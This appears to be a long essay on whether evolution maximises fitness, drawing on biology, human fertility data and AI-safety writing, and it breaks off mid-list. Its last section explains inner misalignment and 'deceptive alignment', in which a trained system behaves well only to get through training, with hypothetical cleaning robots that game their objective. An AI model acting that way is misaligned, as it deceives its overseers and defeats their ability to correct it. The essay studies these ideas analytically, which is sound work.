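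Average fitness can fall even when the climate is constant and food is unlimited. Suppose allele A works well only with allele B of another gene, and allele a only with b. Parents with AB and parents with ab both thrive, but when they mate, some of their young inherit the bad combinations Ab and aB. Selection acts on how well the parents did, and their young may not do as well. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, cites a two-gene model, published by P. A. P. Moran in 1964, in which average fitness declines and the population settles far from any peak in average fitness. Average fitness rises reliably in models with a single gene, random mating, differences in survival only, and fitness that does not depend on how common each type is. Birch reports that this result fails if any of these assumptions is relaxed.

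### Trees and toxins

Selection is frequency-dependent when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is. On an imaginary hillside, fruit bushes leave ten seedlings each. A mutant grows a trunk, which takes energy, but it shades its neighbours and takes water and nutrients they would have used. It leaves twelve seedlings, so trunks spread. When every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and have less energy left for fruit, and each leaves seven. A bush among trees would leave only four, so the trunks stay. The numbers are invented, but they show how frequency-dependent selection can lower average fitness, here from ten seedlings to seven, even though the fitter variant wins at every stage.

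In some cases no type wins permanently. Bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote can kill their competitors and spread. Once all the survivors have the antidote, the toxin no longer kills any of them, so bacteria that make only the antidote save energy and grow faster. After the toxin has gone, the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. They have no protection, so a strain that makes both can invade again.

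Yudkowsky considers this kind of cycle in *Optimization*. If allele A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, we can't rank the three, and he concludes that we can't interpret the system as optimising while it cycles. That seems right if the outcomes we are ranking are the three types of bacterium. We can still predict each replacement from growth rates, so there is a ranking at any one moment, but it depends on which bacteria are already there.

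When fitness is frequency-dependent, selection can even move a population to the worst available point. Suppose birds with medium beaks all compete for medium seeds while small and large seeds go uneaten. Under some conditions, selection first brings the average beak to medium size and then favours birds with smaller or larger beaks, so the population can split in two. Birch notes that such points, which biologists call evolutionary branching points, are minima of fitness.

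### Why selection need not serve the group

The hillside would produce more fruit if no plant grew a trunk. Until the 1960s many biologists assumed that animals avoided such harmful competition for the good of their species. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their food, and that groups that failed to do so had died out. Williams criticised the idea in a 1966 book. An animal that bred without restraint in a restrained group would leave more young than its neighbours, and its descendants would fill the group. Individuals also die and breed far more often than groups die out and found new ones, so selection among individuals normally has a much larger effect.

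Restraint spreads only if new groups keep forming that differ a good deal in their make-up. Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals. In the first, 80 per cent feed sparingly and the food lasts, so a sparing animal leaves 2.4 young and a greedy one 2.6. In the second, only 20 per cent feed sparingly, and the figures are 1.2 and 1.4. Greedy animals leave more young in both groups, so the sparing share falls from 80 to 79 per cent in the first and from 20 to 18 in the second. But the first group produces so many more young that the sparing share across both groups rises from 50 to 57 per cent. This rise cannot last if the groups stay separate, because the greedy share grows in each of them every generation. And if both groups had started half sparing and half greedy, the sparing share would have fallen at once, to 47 per cent.

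Williams proposed using the ratio of males to females to test whether selection acts mainly on groups or on individuals. One male can father many young, so a group grows fastest when most of its members are female. Individual selection usually favours equal numbers, because the rarer sex has more young per head and parents who produce it have more grandchildren. Most species have roughly equal numbers. The best-known exceptions are certain insects and mites whose young mate in small groups of close relatives. These groups differ from one another, and a mother's sons compete mainly with each other.

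Experimenters can create the right conditions. In the 1970s Michael Wade started populations of flour beetles with 16 adults each and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment of 48 populations, he founded the next generation from the populations with the most adults. In another he used those with the fewest. Within three or four generations, population sizes in the two treatments differed severalfold. In a third treatment every population founded one new one, so selection could act only within populations, and numbers declined. Beetles eat each other's eggs and young, and this cannibalism was part of the reason some populations stayed small, so selecting for small groups had not produced the peaceful restraint that Wynne-Edwards imagined.

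William Muir applied the method to laying hens, which injure and kill each other when crowded together. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most may pick some that lay well at their neighbours' expense. Muir housed each father's daughters together and kept or rejected the whole cage. He reported in 1996 that yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third, and that eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year over the experiment. His unselected comparison hens lived one to a cage, so other differences between years may explain part of the sudden fall in mortality. The cage-mates were also sisters or half-sisters, and by Hamilton's rule selection can favour consideration for relatives without any appeal to groups. Still, both experiments show that selection among groups can produce large changes. Wild groups seldom meet the conditions for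 such selection as well as Muir's cages did, so most biologists do not expect organisms to act for the good of their species.

### Do organisms maximise their own fitness?

Ecologists who study animal behaviour usually assume instead that an animal acts as if it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible. They work out which strategy would achieve that and compare it with what the animal does. Most population geneticists doubt that their own theory justifies this practice. Birch quotes one of them, A. W. F. Edwards, who wrote in 2007 that hill-climbing metaphors are too crude for the complexities of heredity.

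In *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*, Grafen (2008) argues that geneticists and ecologists mean different things by optimisation. Geneticists ask whether a population's average fitness rises as its allele frequencies change. Ecologists ask which phenotype, meaning which body and behaviour, would serve an individual best. Let Φ be the set of phenotypes an individual could have and f(φ) the number of offspring it would have with phenotype φ. The ecologists' problem is to find the φ in Φ with the highest f(φ). Average fitness doesn't appear in this problem, so Grafen considers it irrelevant that average fitness sometimes falls. The trees on the hillside illustrate his point, since each has the best phenotype available to it given that its neighbours have trunks.

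Grafen then connects the ecologists' problem to genetics. Suppose all the animals in a population leave the same number of offspring, and one of them switches from phenotype φ to another phenotype α. A gene that only this animal carries will become more common if and only if f(α) is greater than f(φ). If no possible switch would make such a gene spread, no phenotype in Φ is better than the ones the animals already have, so all of them are maximising. Conversely, if they all have the best phenotype, no switch can help and selection has no differences in fitness to act on. Grafen admits that these results are obvious in such a simple model, but he values the proof because it shows which steps need to change in more realistic models. He also extends it to animals that face uncertainty.

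The simple model assumes that an animal's number of offspring depends on its own phenotype alone. This excludes social behaviour, as well as the trees and the toxin-making bacteria. Sarkar presses this objection in *Formal Darwinism*, arguing that frequency-dependent selection typically does not maximise average fitness and cannot plausibly be said to maximise anything closely related to it.

Game theory offers a partial answer. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is the best response to what the others are doing, as with trees on a hillside. Birch agrees that this is a meaningful kind of maximisation by individuals. It applies only where a population settles down, so it does not cover the bacteria, whose best response keeps changing.

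Even when a population settles, heredity can prevent all its members from having the fittest phenotype. In regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell allele are protected from the disease, while people with no copies are vulnerable to it and people with two have sickle-cell anaemia. The allele can stay at a constant frequency, but when both parents have one copy, on average a quarter of their children inherit two copies and another quarter inherit none. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared such a population to a streetcar at a temporary stop. A mutation that gave the same protection and bred true would spread and set the population moving again, and he argued that the last stop is a Nash equilibrium. His argument applies only to the very long run, and the right mutation may never occur.

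Grafen distinguishes the existence of the ecologists' problem from the claim that evolution solves it. Critics think this leaves too much unresolved. The philosopher Samir Okasha, writing with Cédric Paternotte, questioned how Grafen's proofs support ecologists in practice, since ecologists must also assume that good phenotypes were available for selection to act on. Birch concludes that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's proofs establish a biologically significant law of maximisation. He recommends looking for principles that hold under stated conditions and then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved.

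That standard is sensible, and some traits meet it well. A peppered moth's colour depends mainly on one gene, and the advantage of that colour depends mainly on tree bark and predatory birds, so we can safely say that selection brings moths close to the best available colour. For trunks and toxins, the best option depends on what competitors do. But Birch also warns the geneticists that abandoning all talk of maximisation makes it harder to explain why changes in gene frequency so regularly produce well-adapted organisms.

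### Is fitness the target or only the measure?

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI safety, has a more basic objection to the claim that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He argues that selection targets particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly selection favours them. He illustrates this with an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths.

The breeder starts with 100 moths. Their colour depends on one gene with a pale allele, B1, and a dark allele, B2. There are 36 moths with two pale alleles, 48 with one of each, and 16 with two dark alleles, which makes 120 copies of B1 and 80 of B2. The breeder judges by eye and lets all of the 36 breed, along with three-quarters of the 48 and half of the 16. Each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, with these results:

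| Alleles | Moths | Moths that breed | B1 copies passed on | B2 copies passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1B1 | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| B1B2 | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| B2B2 | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The pale allele's fitness is 5,400 / 120 = 45, and the dark allele's is 2,600 / 80 = 32.5. The pale allele's frequency rises from 60 to 67.5 per cent.

Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder optimises the moths for fitness. The breeder wants pale moths, and the numbers 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeding favours them. The moths a breeder selects have the highest fitness by definition. The calculation would be the same if birds had selected the moths, so he concludes that natural selection, too, optimises for traits such as colour. Its targets also change, as they did when soot darkened the trees and again when the air became cleaner,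 whereas engineers who train a network to classify pictures keep the same criterion throughout. Sotala infers that a trained system should be more likely than an evolved one to do what its training selected for.

A commenter accepted the arithmetic but replied that cause and effect run in different directions in the two cases. The breeder could choose a colour at random, and that choice would determine the fitness of each allele. In a wood, the bark and the birds determine which moths survive and reproduce, and the colour of the population follows. Either pale or dark moths can become common, depending on which colour helps them reproduce. The commenter therefore thought survival and reproduction described the target better than any particular colour.

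Yudkowsky's test of whether a ranking helps us predict supports the commenter. Knowing only that selection had favoured dark moths in 1880 would have given no one a reason to expect pale ones a century later. Someone who also knew about the cleaner air could have predicted the reversal by ranking the colours by expected reproduction. We can estimate which colour will survive better without counting any offspring, as Walton and Stevens did by comparing wings with lichen using a model of bird vision, so the prediction is not true by definition.

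The commenter also denied that changing targets set evolution apart from AI training. Targets often change in reinforcement learning, especially when several systems learn by playing against each other. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against versions of itself, might have earned reward early in training for a tactic that beat weak opponents, but would have earned nothing for it once the opponents had learned to defend against it.

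Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, even if the best tactics changed. Selection, by contrast, first favoured bacteria that made a toxin and then bacteria that didn't, which he compared to rewarding AlphaGo for winning and later for losing. This comparison seems mistaken, because making the toxin corresponds to a tactic and reproducing corresponds to winning. Throughout the cycle, selection favoured the bacteria that left more descendants.

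Sotala's distinction between target and measure also applies to training. Another commenter observed that in a standard form of reinforcement learning, the reward multiplies the size of each update. It determines how strongly training reinforces the actions the system has just taken, much as 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly the breeder favoured each allele. If the distinction shows that evolution doesn't optimise for fitness, then it also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't optimise for reward. The argument would then give no reason to expect trained systems to pursue reward more faithfully than animals pursue fitness.

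## Why do evolved creatures want things other than reproduction?

### Two ways to explain a behaviour

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer home in New Hampshire had started its flight south on a particular night in late August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate and cold air arrived that night. Another is that warblers eat insects, which vanish in winter, so birds that left in time had more descendants than birds that stayed. Mayr called the events in the bird's body and surroundings proximate causes, and the history of selection behind them ultimate causes. In 1963 the zoologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about a behaviour: what triggers it, how it develops during an animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved from earlier behaviour.

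Both of Mayr's answers can be true even if the warbler has no idea of winter, and hunger works the same way. The proximate cause of eating is that an empty stomach is unpleasant and food tastes good. The ultimate cause is that ancestors who felt this way left more descendants than those who felt it less.

Natural selection acts on what animals do, whatever their reasons. Two animals that behave identically in every situation they meet leave the same number of young, even if one wants food and the other wants descendants. Selection therefore doesn't favour wanting descendants over wanting food. If wanting descendants also requires a larger brain or slower decisions, selection works against it. Hunger, sexual desire and attachment to children are proxy goals, which correlated with reproduction in the past but are distinct from it.

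### Executing adaptations

Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation also makes a claim about past surroundings, since the trait must have been useful in particular conditions that lasted long enough for selection to act. Biologists call those conditions the species' ancestral environment.

*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) argues that past selection explains how animals behave now. An animal receives its genes at conception, and selection shaped those genes before the animal met any of the conditions it will live in. If its behaviour still raises its fitness, that is because it has adaptations to past conditions and the present resembles those conditions in the ways that matter. Today's selection pressures will affect future generations, but they can't explain how today's animals are built.

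Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that social behaviour might vary within a species because animals apply a single deep rule, such as to rear as many offspring as possible, in different circumstances. Austin Hughes argued that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was methodologically weak. Tooby and Cosmides reply that this confuses the process of selection with its products. Selection resembles the pursuit of a goal, and animals do pursue goals, so people mistakenly assume that the two goals are the same.

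Tooby and Cosmides describe organisms as adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximisers, a phrase Yudkowsky quotes on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his essays. His example is human taste buds, which suit a world of apples, roast rabbit and frequent near-starvation, though people now use them in a world of cheap chocolate. Tooby and Cosmides use the example of a woman who salts her eggs. They think we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism met the body's need for salt when it was evolving, rather than make the mistake of asking how the salt increases her fitness.

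One critic compared the claim that animals execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness to saying that the chess computer Deep Blue executes instructions and doesn't try to win. Deep Blue tries to win by executing instructions, so the contrast seems to confuse how with why. But Deep Blue evaluates positions, so if its opponent does something unexpected, it works out afresh which moves lead to good ones. An animal that executes an adaptation does not work out afresh which actions lead to offspring. The two descriptions of animals give the same predictions in familiar conditions, so ecologists can often treat animals as if they were maximising fitness, but the predictions differ when conditions change.

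### Why a goal of spreading genes did not evolve

Yudkowsky asks in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) why humans don't care only about their inclusive fitness. He rejects the answer that a creature like that would starve because it felt no hunger, since it would eat if it knew that starving animals have no descendants. It would also explore its surroundings if it knew that explorers had left more young, and it would stop eating sweets once they became harmful. He concludes that such a mind is possible in principle, so its absence needs another explanation.

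One reason is that no animal had the concept of fitness while its desires were evolving. Darwin and Wallace published their theory in 1858, and Hamilton worked out inclusive fitness only in 1964. The concept is also easy to get wrong. Relatedness depends on the genes that vary within a population, so a sister is related by one half and a chimpanzee hardly at all. *Thou Art Godshatter* gives the example of someone concluding that helping a chimpanzee is nearly as good as helping oneself, because chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of our genes. A creature with a rough notion of fitness and no modern biology would make serious mistakes of this kind.

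Reproduction is also a poor source of feedback for learning. Someone who has a first child at 20 has already eaten more than 20,000 meals, and the birth doesn't show which of them helped. Much of the result arrives even later, as grandchildren, when the person may be dead. Sweetness arrives within seconds of the first bite, so a brain that finds sugar rewarding can quickly learn which trees to visit. The brain doesn't have to learn the link between sugar and offspring, because selection over many generations has already built it into the sense of taste.

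Working out how an action will affect reproduction also takes a lot of computation. Suppose a hunter is deciding whether to give meat to a cousin. Hamilton's rule requires their relatedness, which is 1/8, and how many future offspring the hunter would lose and the cousin would gain. Those numbers depend on each one's hunger and age, whether the cousin will return the favour and whether the next hunt succeeds. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023) that a brain running on 20 watts can't do this calculation directly. In his view, any good design under that limit must pursue a complicated set of proxies.

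Tooby and Cosmides went further and thought that probably no computational system could have fitness as its goal. That seems too strong, because people who know some biology can pursue a rough version of the goal, and a few appear to, such as men who donate sperm as often as they can. The obstacles explain why the goal didn't evolve in animals without language or science, but they don't show that no mind could have it.

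By the time humans could reason about distant consequences, brains had been learning from rewards for hundreds of millions of years, and the new ability served the desires that were already there. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes this ability as a fairly simple addition to an existing brain. Replacing the desires with a single goal would have needed many coordinated changes, and the early ones would have brought no advantage. Selection cannot make such a change for the same reason that it cannot turn the human retina the right way round. Yudkowsky calls the outcome "a thousand shards of desire", among them love of children, status, music and learning. His title comes from a Vernor Vinge novel, in which godshatter is what remains of a godlike mind's knowledge and purposes after they have been crammed into a human head.

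This history is plausible, but nobody can rerun it. The claim that animals execute adaptations is easier to test because researchers can put animals in conditions their ancestors never encountered.

### Red rods, giant eggs and beer bottles

A herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip. Its chicks peck at the spot, and the parent regurgitates food. Around 1950, Tinbergen and his colleagues offered chicks cardboard and plaster models to find out which features made them peck. A thin red rod with white bands near the end attracted more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described an oystercatcher, a shorebird, that tried to sit on an artificial egg several times the size of its own, which lay beside it. Biologists call such exaggerated objects supernormal stimuli.

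A gull chick follows a rule something like "peck at long, red, contrasting things", and in the nest its parent's bill fits that rule best. The same rule makes it peck at a rod, which would not interest a chick that wanted food and understood where it came from. Likewise, a bird that prefers larger eggs will choose well among the eggs it normally encounters. No oystercatcher lost young by preferring an impossibly large egg, so selection never set an upper limit on the preference.

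The best-known case outside the laboratory comes from Dongara in Western Australia, where in September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males of the local jewel beetle trying to mate with discarded stubbies, a short type of beer bottle. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are larger and cannot fly, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. Gwynne and Rentz set out four bottles on open ground, and within half an hour two had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles, and each stayed until the men removed it.

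*Beetles on the Bottle* (Gwynne and Rentz, 1983) suggests that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps on it attracted male beetles to beer bottles. The bumps resemble the pits on a female's wing cases. WGBH's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that the bottles were long dry, so beer was not the attraction. One male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals. Rentz told Live Science, in *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, that ants were dragging beetles off the bottles and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

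The test was small and did not include smooth bottles or bottles of another colour, so the role of the bumps is a guess, though a reasonable one. The males' persistence is harder to dispute. A male would have left the bottle if he wanted offspring, or if he merely wanted a female and could recognise his mistake.

Gwynne told Live Science that he had never heard of a female animal making such an error. His explanation is that sperm takes little energy to make, so a male loses little by an occasional mistake, whereas a female invests far more in each brood. On this view, selection had made males about as cautious as they needed to be before people began throwing bottles out of cars.

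Selection could take hundreds of generations to correct such a mistake. Suppose a mutation's only effect is to make male beetles inspect partners more carefully, and that they lose 1 per cent of their matings as a result. Before there were bottles, the mutation would have disappeared. Now suppose that careless males lose 5 per cent of their matings to bottles and careful males lose none that way. The ratio of careful to careless males then grows by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 4 per cent, each generation. If the mutation passed only from father to son, it would take about 220 generations to spread from 1 to 99 per cent of males, and many beetles would still mount bottles during that time. Most other forms of inheritance would make the spread slower.

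### Fewer children in richer societies

Humans have changed their own surroundings far more than Australians changed the beetles'. Contraceptive pills came on sale in 1960, less than three human generations ago, but families had started shrinking before then. In most European countries, the decline began in the late nineteenth century and lasted until about 1970, according to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*. The number of children per mother fell from typically more than five to fewer than three. After that, women began to have their first child later, often at around 30, and many countries fell below two children per woman.

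The decline has since spread to most of the world. The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having 2.25 children on average, compared with about five in the 1950s. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the number needed to keep a population stable without migration. South Korea's average was 0.75 that year.

Biologists find this puzzling because animals usually have more young when resources are plentiful, but births fell as people grew richer. One possible explanation is that parents with fewer children can give each of them more education and money. If these advantages helped the children raise larger or more secure families of their own, the parents might end up with more descendants after several generations. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have argued along these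 lines.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the idea with unusually good records. They started with 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. They calculated each person's long-term fitness by estimating how many more children each living descendant would have, multiplying that number by the descendant's relatedness to the person, and adding up the results. A granddaughter of 25 who could expect another 1.6 children would add 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. A son of 65 would add nothing, but his children and grandchildren would count.

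Small families helped children succeed. People who grew up with at most one sibling had school marks 0.33 standard deviations higher than people from families of seven or more, after allowing for their parents' occupation and other differences. They were also more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. Some of these advantages lasted for several generations, and the educational advantages were greatest in families that were already well off.

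But the advantages did not lead to more descendants. People in the Uppsala group had 1.7 children on average, and their long-term fitness rose in a straight line with their number of children, even in the largest families. If having fewer children led to more descendants in later generations, the line should have bent downwards somewhere. The number of children alone accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in long-term fitness.

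The study covers one region of a country with a strong welfare state, and it has no data on genes. People who had many children may also have differed in health or character from people who had few, so the line doesn't show exactly what would have happened if someone had chosen to have another child. Still, the study shows no sign of the hidden benefit that the theory requires, and smaller studies in other rich countries had also found no such benefit in the next generation.

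In the past, when neglected children often died, some poor parents may have lost little fitness by having fewer children and looking after them better. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, used church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland to follow families over three generations. Among landless families, each additional birth added less to the mother's fitness, because fewer of the children in large families lived to adulthood. Landowners did not show these diminishing returns. Bolund et al. (2017) also compare the Swedish findings with conflicting results from other populations.

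The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan proposed an explanation that fits both countries. He thinks people evolved to seek wealth and status and to weigh these against having more children, because for most of human history wealth and status helped children survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's education, while nearly every child survives anyway. Parents still make the old trade-off, but it no longer leaves them with more descendants. Goodman and colleagues regard their results as evidence for this kind of explanation, in which people's decisions lag behind a changed environment.

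Other researchers emphasise contraception, women's education, housing costs or the spread of new ideas about family life, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists several rival evolutionary theories. The Swedish figures count against any theory in which today's small families maximise long-term fitness, but they don't show which of the remaining explanations is right.

### Is selection catching up?

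Selection still acts on people in rich countries, because they differ in how many children they have and some of that variation is heritable. Its effects are small compared with the social changes of the same period. In 2016 Jonathan Beauchamp studied about 20,000 Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He used polygenic scores, which add up the small statistical associations between many DNA variants and a trait. People with higher scores for education had fewer children, and he estimated that selection was lowering the genetic tendency towards education by the equivalent of about a month and a half of schooling per generation. Actual schooling rose by several years over the twentieth century.

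In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues found a similar decline in Iceland, where the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a change of one standard deviation would take about a thousand years. Such scores partly reflect families' circumstances, and the pattern doesn't hold for every related trait or population. When *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men* compared brothers, men in the lowest category of measured ability had 0.58 fewer children than men with an average score, and men in the highest category had 0.14 more.

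The breeder's equation gives a rough estimate of how fast selection should raise family size. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports an average of 2.67 children, with a standard deviation of 1.36, in a group of Chilean women past childbearing age. A woman with four children contributes twice as many people to the next generation as a woman with two, so the selection differential is the variance divided by the average, 1.36² / 2.67 = 0.69 children. Felix Tropf and colleagues estimated in 2015, from British and Dutch women, that common DNA variants explain about 10 per cent of the variation in number of children. With a heritability of 0.1, family size would rise by 0.07 children per generation, and even with a heritability of 0.3 it would rise by only 0.2.

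European fertility fell by at least two children in about four generations, or half a child per generation. Selection on this scale could not have prevented the fall, though it could matter over many centuries if conditions stayed the same. The calculation leaves out upbringing, which could speed up the process if children from large families also learn to want large families. The process could slow again if many of them adopt their neighbours' habits.

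### What people still want

Kaj Sotala thinks the fall in births gives a misleading picture of human motives. In his view, evolution gave people desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, but people also want other things, and culture and circumstances affect how they weigh these desires. He cites a 2022 survey in which 78 per cent of respondents had children or wanted them.

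He also points out that people limited their families long before modern contraception. Sex alone didn't produce descendants, because a baby dies unless someone chooses to care for it. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Farmers, who can put older children to work, have tended to have larger families than foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp. Other methods of limiting families were gentler. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes how !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their children for longer where there are many predators, which delays the next conception.

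Sotala infers that nothing in human motivation has broken down. In his view, people weigh children against other goods as they always have, and modern life resembles foraging more than farming in that children cost a great deal and earn nothing. The evidence supports his claim that people's motives have not changed. They did not want descendants above all else even before the pill.

But a critic of his essay replied that nobody needs to claim that motives have changed, only that the same desires used to result in many surviving children and now result in fewer. The Ache mother who could not carry two infants may have raised more children to adulthood by giving one up, whereas the Uppsala parents who stopped at two left fewer descendants than those who went on, with no sign of a later gain. The comparison is quite uncertain because no one has measured the long-term fitness of Ache families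 in the same way. Yet we would expect this pattern if people were executing adaptations, since the trade-off can persist while its effect on fitness reverses.

Wanting children is also not the same as wanting as many descendants as possible. Most of the 78 per cent presumably want a few children whom they can love and bring up well. Tooby and Cosmides would count that desire as another adaptation, closer to reproduction than a liking for sugar is, but still distinct from it.

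### Counting people

Cannell goes further than Sotala and calls human evolution a great success. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that the right measure is the number of copies of human genes. There are more than eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand of each of the other great apes, so humans outnumber each by a factor of over 10,000. He also says that if intelligent animals tended to lose interest in reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that had died out, but we have found none.

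Cannell discussed this with a writer who uses the pseudonym TekhneMakre and who measures fitness by the relative frequency of a person's genes in the next generation. TekhneMakre asks whether people could have left more descendants if they had been trying to. Many plainly could have. Men could have many more children through sperm donation, yet few are interested, and couples who could afford another child use contraception. Cannell replies in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that in most species many individuals leave no young at all, and that selection depends on such failures. He accepts that most people do not aim at fitness but calls this "true but uninteresting", because he cares about how the species as a whole has done.

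To decide which measure describes selection, TekhneMakre imagines two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than their neighbours, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. Gene A spreads through the population and gene B disappears, even though there would be more animals if B had spread instead. The trees in the previous section were like carriers of gene A, since trunks spread while the number of seedlings fell. Another participant in the discussion objected that a gene could then count as a perfect success if it spread to every member of a species while reducing the species from a million animals to ten. The measure does imply this, and it is a fair description of selection, which cannot foresee extinction.

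Cannell replies that gene A could fail in the long run by being too successful, so selection among groups and species works against such genes. The experiments with beetles and hens showed that selection among groups can have this effect, but it is usually much weaker than selection among individuals. Relative frequency therefore better describes the process that produced human desires. A large population is also poor evidence of what people want. Before farming there were probably only a few million people, with much the same desires as ours. Most of the increase since then came from farming, medicine and industry, which people developed mainly to live longer and more comfortably.

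Population size is still a sensible measure of whether a mismatch between selection's criterion and what individuals want leads to disaster, and so far humans have flourished. The result is also mostly favourable on Sotala's measure, which is whether people still want the particular things that selection favoured wanting. But if the question is whether a process can produce minds that share its criterion, the relevant evidence is what individuals try to do, and humans are a clear case in which the process did not produce such minds. AI-safety writers disagree about human evolution partly because they are asking different questions.

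Judged by population, humans are a reproductive success, but that may change. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then shrink slowly. Cannell does not accept forecasts as evidence, and a slow decline from ten billion would still leave humans far from extinction. TekhneMakre thinks people's present intentions already count as evidence, since some hope to replace DNA altogether, for example by moving human minds into computers. If they succeeded, the number of human genes could fall to zero while people went on getting what they want.

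## What do AI-safety writers infer from evolution?

Writers on AI safety draw three conclusions from human evolution. The first is that training a system for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. The second is that ability can jump when a mind starts to learn faster than the process that built it. The third is that a blind search can produce working designs that nobody understands. All three often appear in the same essay, but they have different premises, and any of them could be wrong while the others are right.

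### A mind that wants something else

Set out in steps, the inference about goals is:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised inclusive fitness.
2. Its products include humans, who make plans to reach goals.
3. People plan for things like food, love and status, which went along with inclusive fitness in the ancestral environment but are distinct from it.
4. Training also scores a system's behaviour and not the goals behind it.
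5. So training can produce a system that plans for a goal distinct from the training objective.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues, counts a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in but doesn't search, so it isn't an optimiser. Neither is a plant, which on their account only carries out responses that natural selection fixed in advance. Humans do search, which is why they can do things no ancestor did, such as build computers. This definition is much narrower than Yudkowsky's, which counts any process that reliably produces high-ranking outcomes.

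An outer optimiser is a process that shapes a system, such as natural selection or gradient descent. An inner optimiser is a system produced by that process which searches for ways to reach a goal. Hubinger and colleagues call these the base optimiser and the mesa-optimiser. Inner misalignment is a difference between the inner optimiser's goal and the training objective. It can occur even when engineers choose the right objective, so it is a separate problem from choosing the wrong one, such as rewarding a chatbot for pleasing people when the engineers want it to tell the truth.

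The arrangement amounts to a search inside a search. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and π for a plan of action. The inner optimiser picks the plan that is best by its own objective, and training picks the parameters whose plan is best by the training objective:

π(θ) = the π that maximises O_inner(π, θ)

θ* = the θ that maximises O_outer(π(θ))

Training scores only the plan, so two sets of parameters with different inner objectives get the same score if they lead to the same plans in every training situation.

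Hubinger and colleagues give the example of cleaning robots that all leave the floor clean during training. One robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, so when it later finds a way to scatter the dust again, it does so and keeps sweeping. Another robot's goal is to have dust in its vacuum cleaner, so it vacuums up the soil in the potted plants. Both go wrong because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and later ones.

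According to the paper, whether training produces inner optimisers depends on the task and the training method. Search helps most when a system faces too many different situations to store a good response to each. Many training methods also favour simple solutions, which can favour search because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. But searching takes time, so penalising slow answers makes ready-made rules more likely.

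Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "deceptive alignment" for an inner optimiser that behaves well only to get through training. Such a system would have to have goals that extend beyond its next parameter update, know roughly what training favours, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually. Human evolution offers no example, because no ancestor knew what selection favoured. Any case for deceptive alignment has to come from reasoning about AI systems or from experiments on them.

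In point 16 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact, simple loss function doesn't create a mind that pursues that loss function. His evidence is that humans don't pursue inclusive fitness. One counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a trained mind must adopt its training objective, but it can't show how often training fails in this way or how far the resulting goal will be from the objective.

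### A jump in ability

The inference about speed involves two learning processes, one inside the other:

1. Natural selection changes brains slowly, over many generations.
2. Human brains learn within a lifetime, and people pass on what they learn.
3. Once knowledge began to accumulate, human abilities grew enormously in a period too short for much genetic change.
4. Training may produce an AI system that learns, or improves AI systems, much faster than the training process improves it.
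5. So AI ability could jump, and earlier progress might give little warning.

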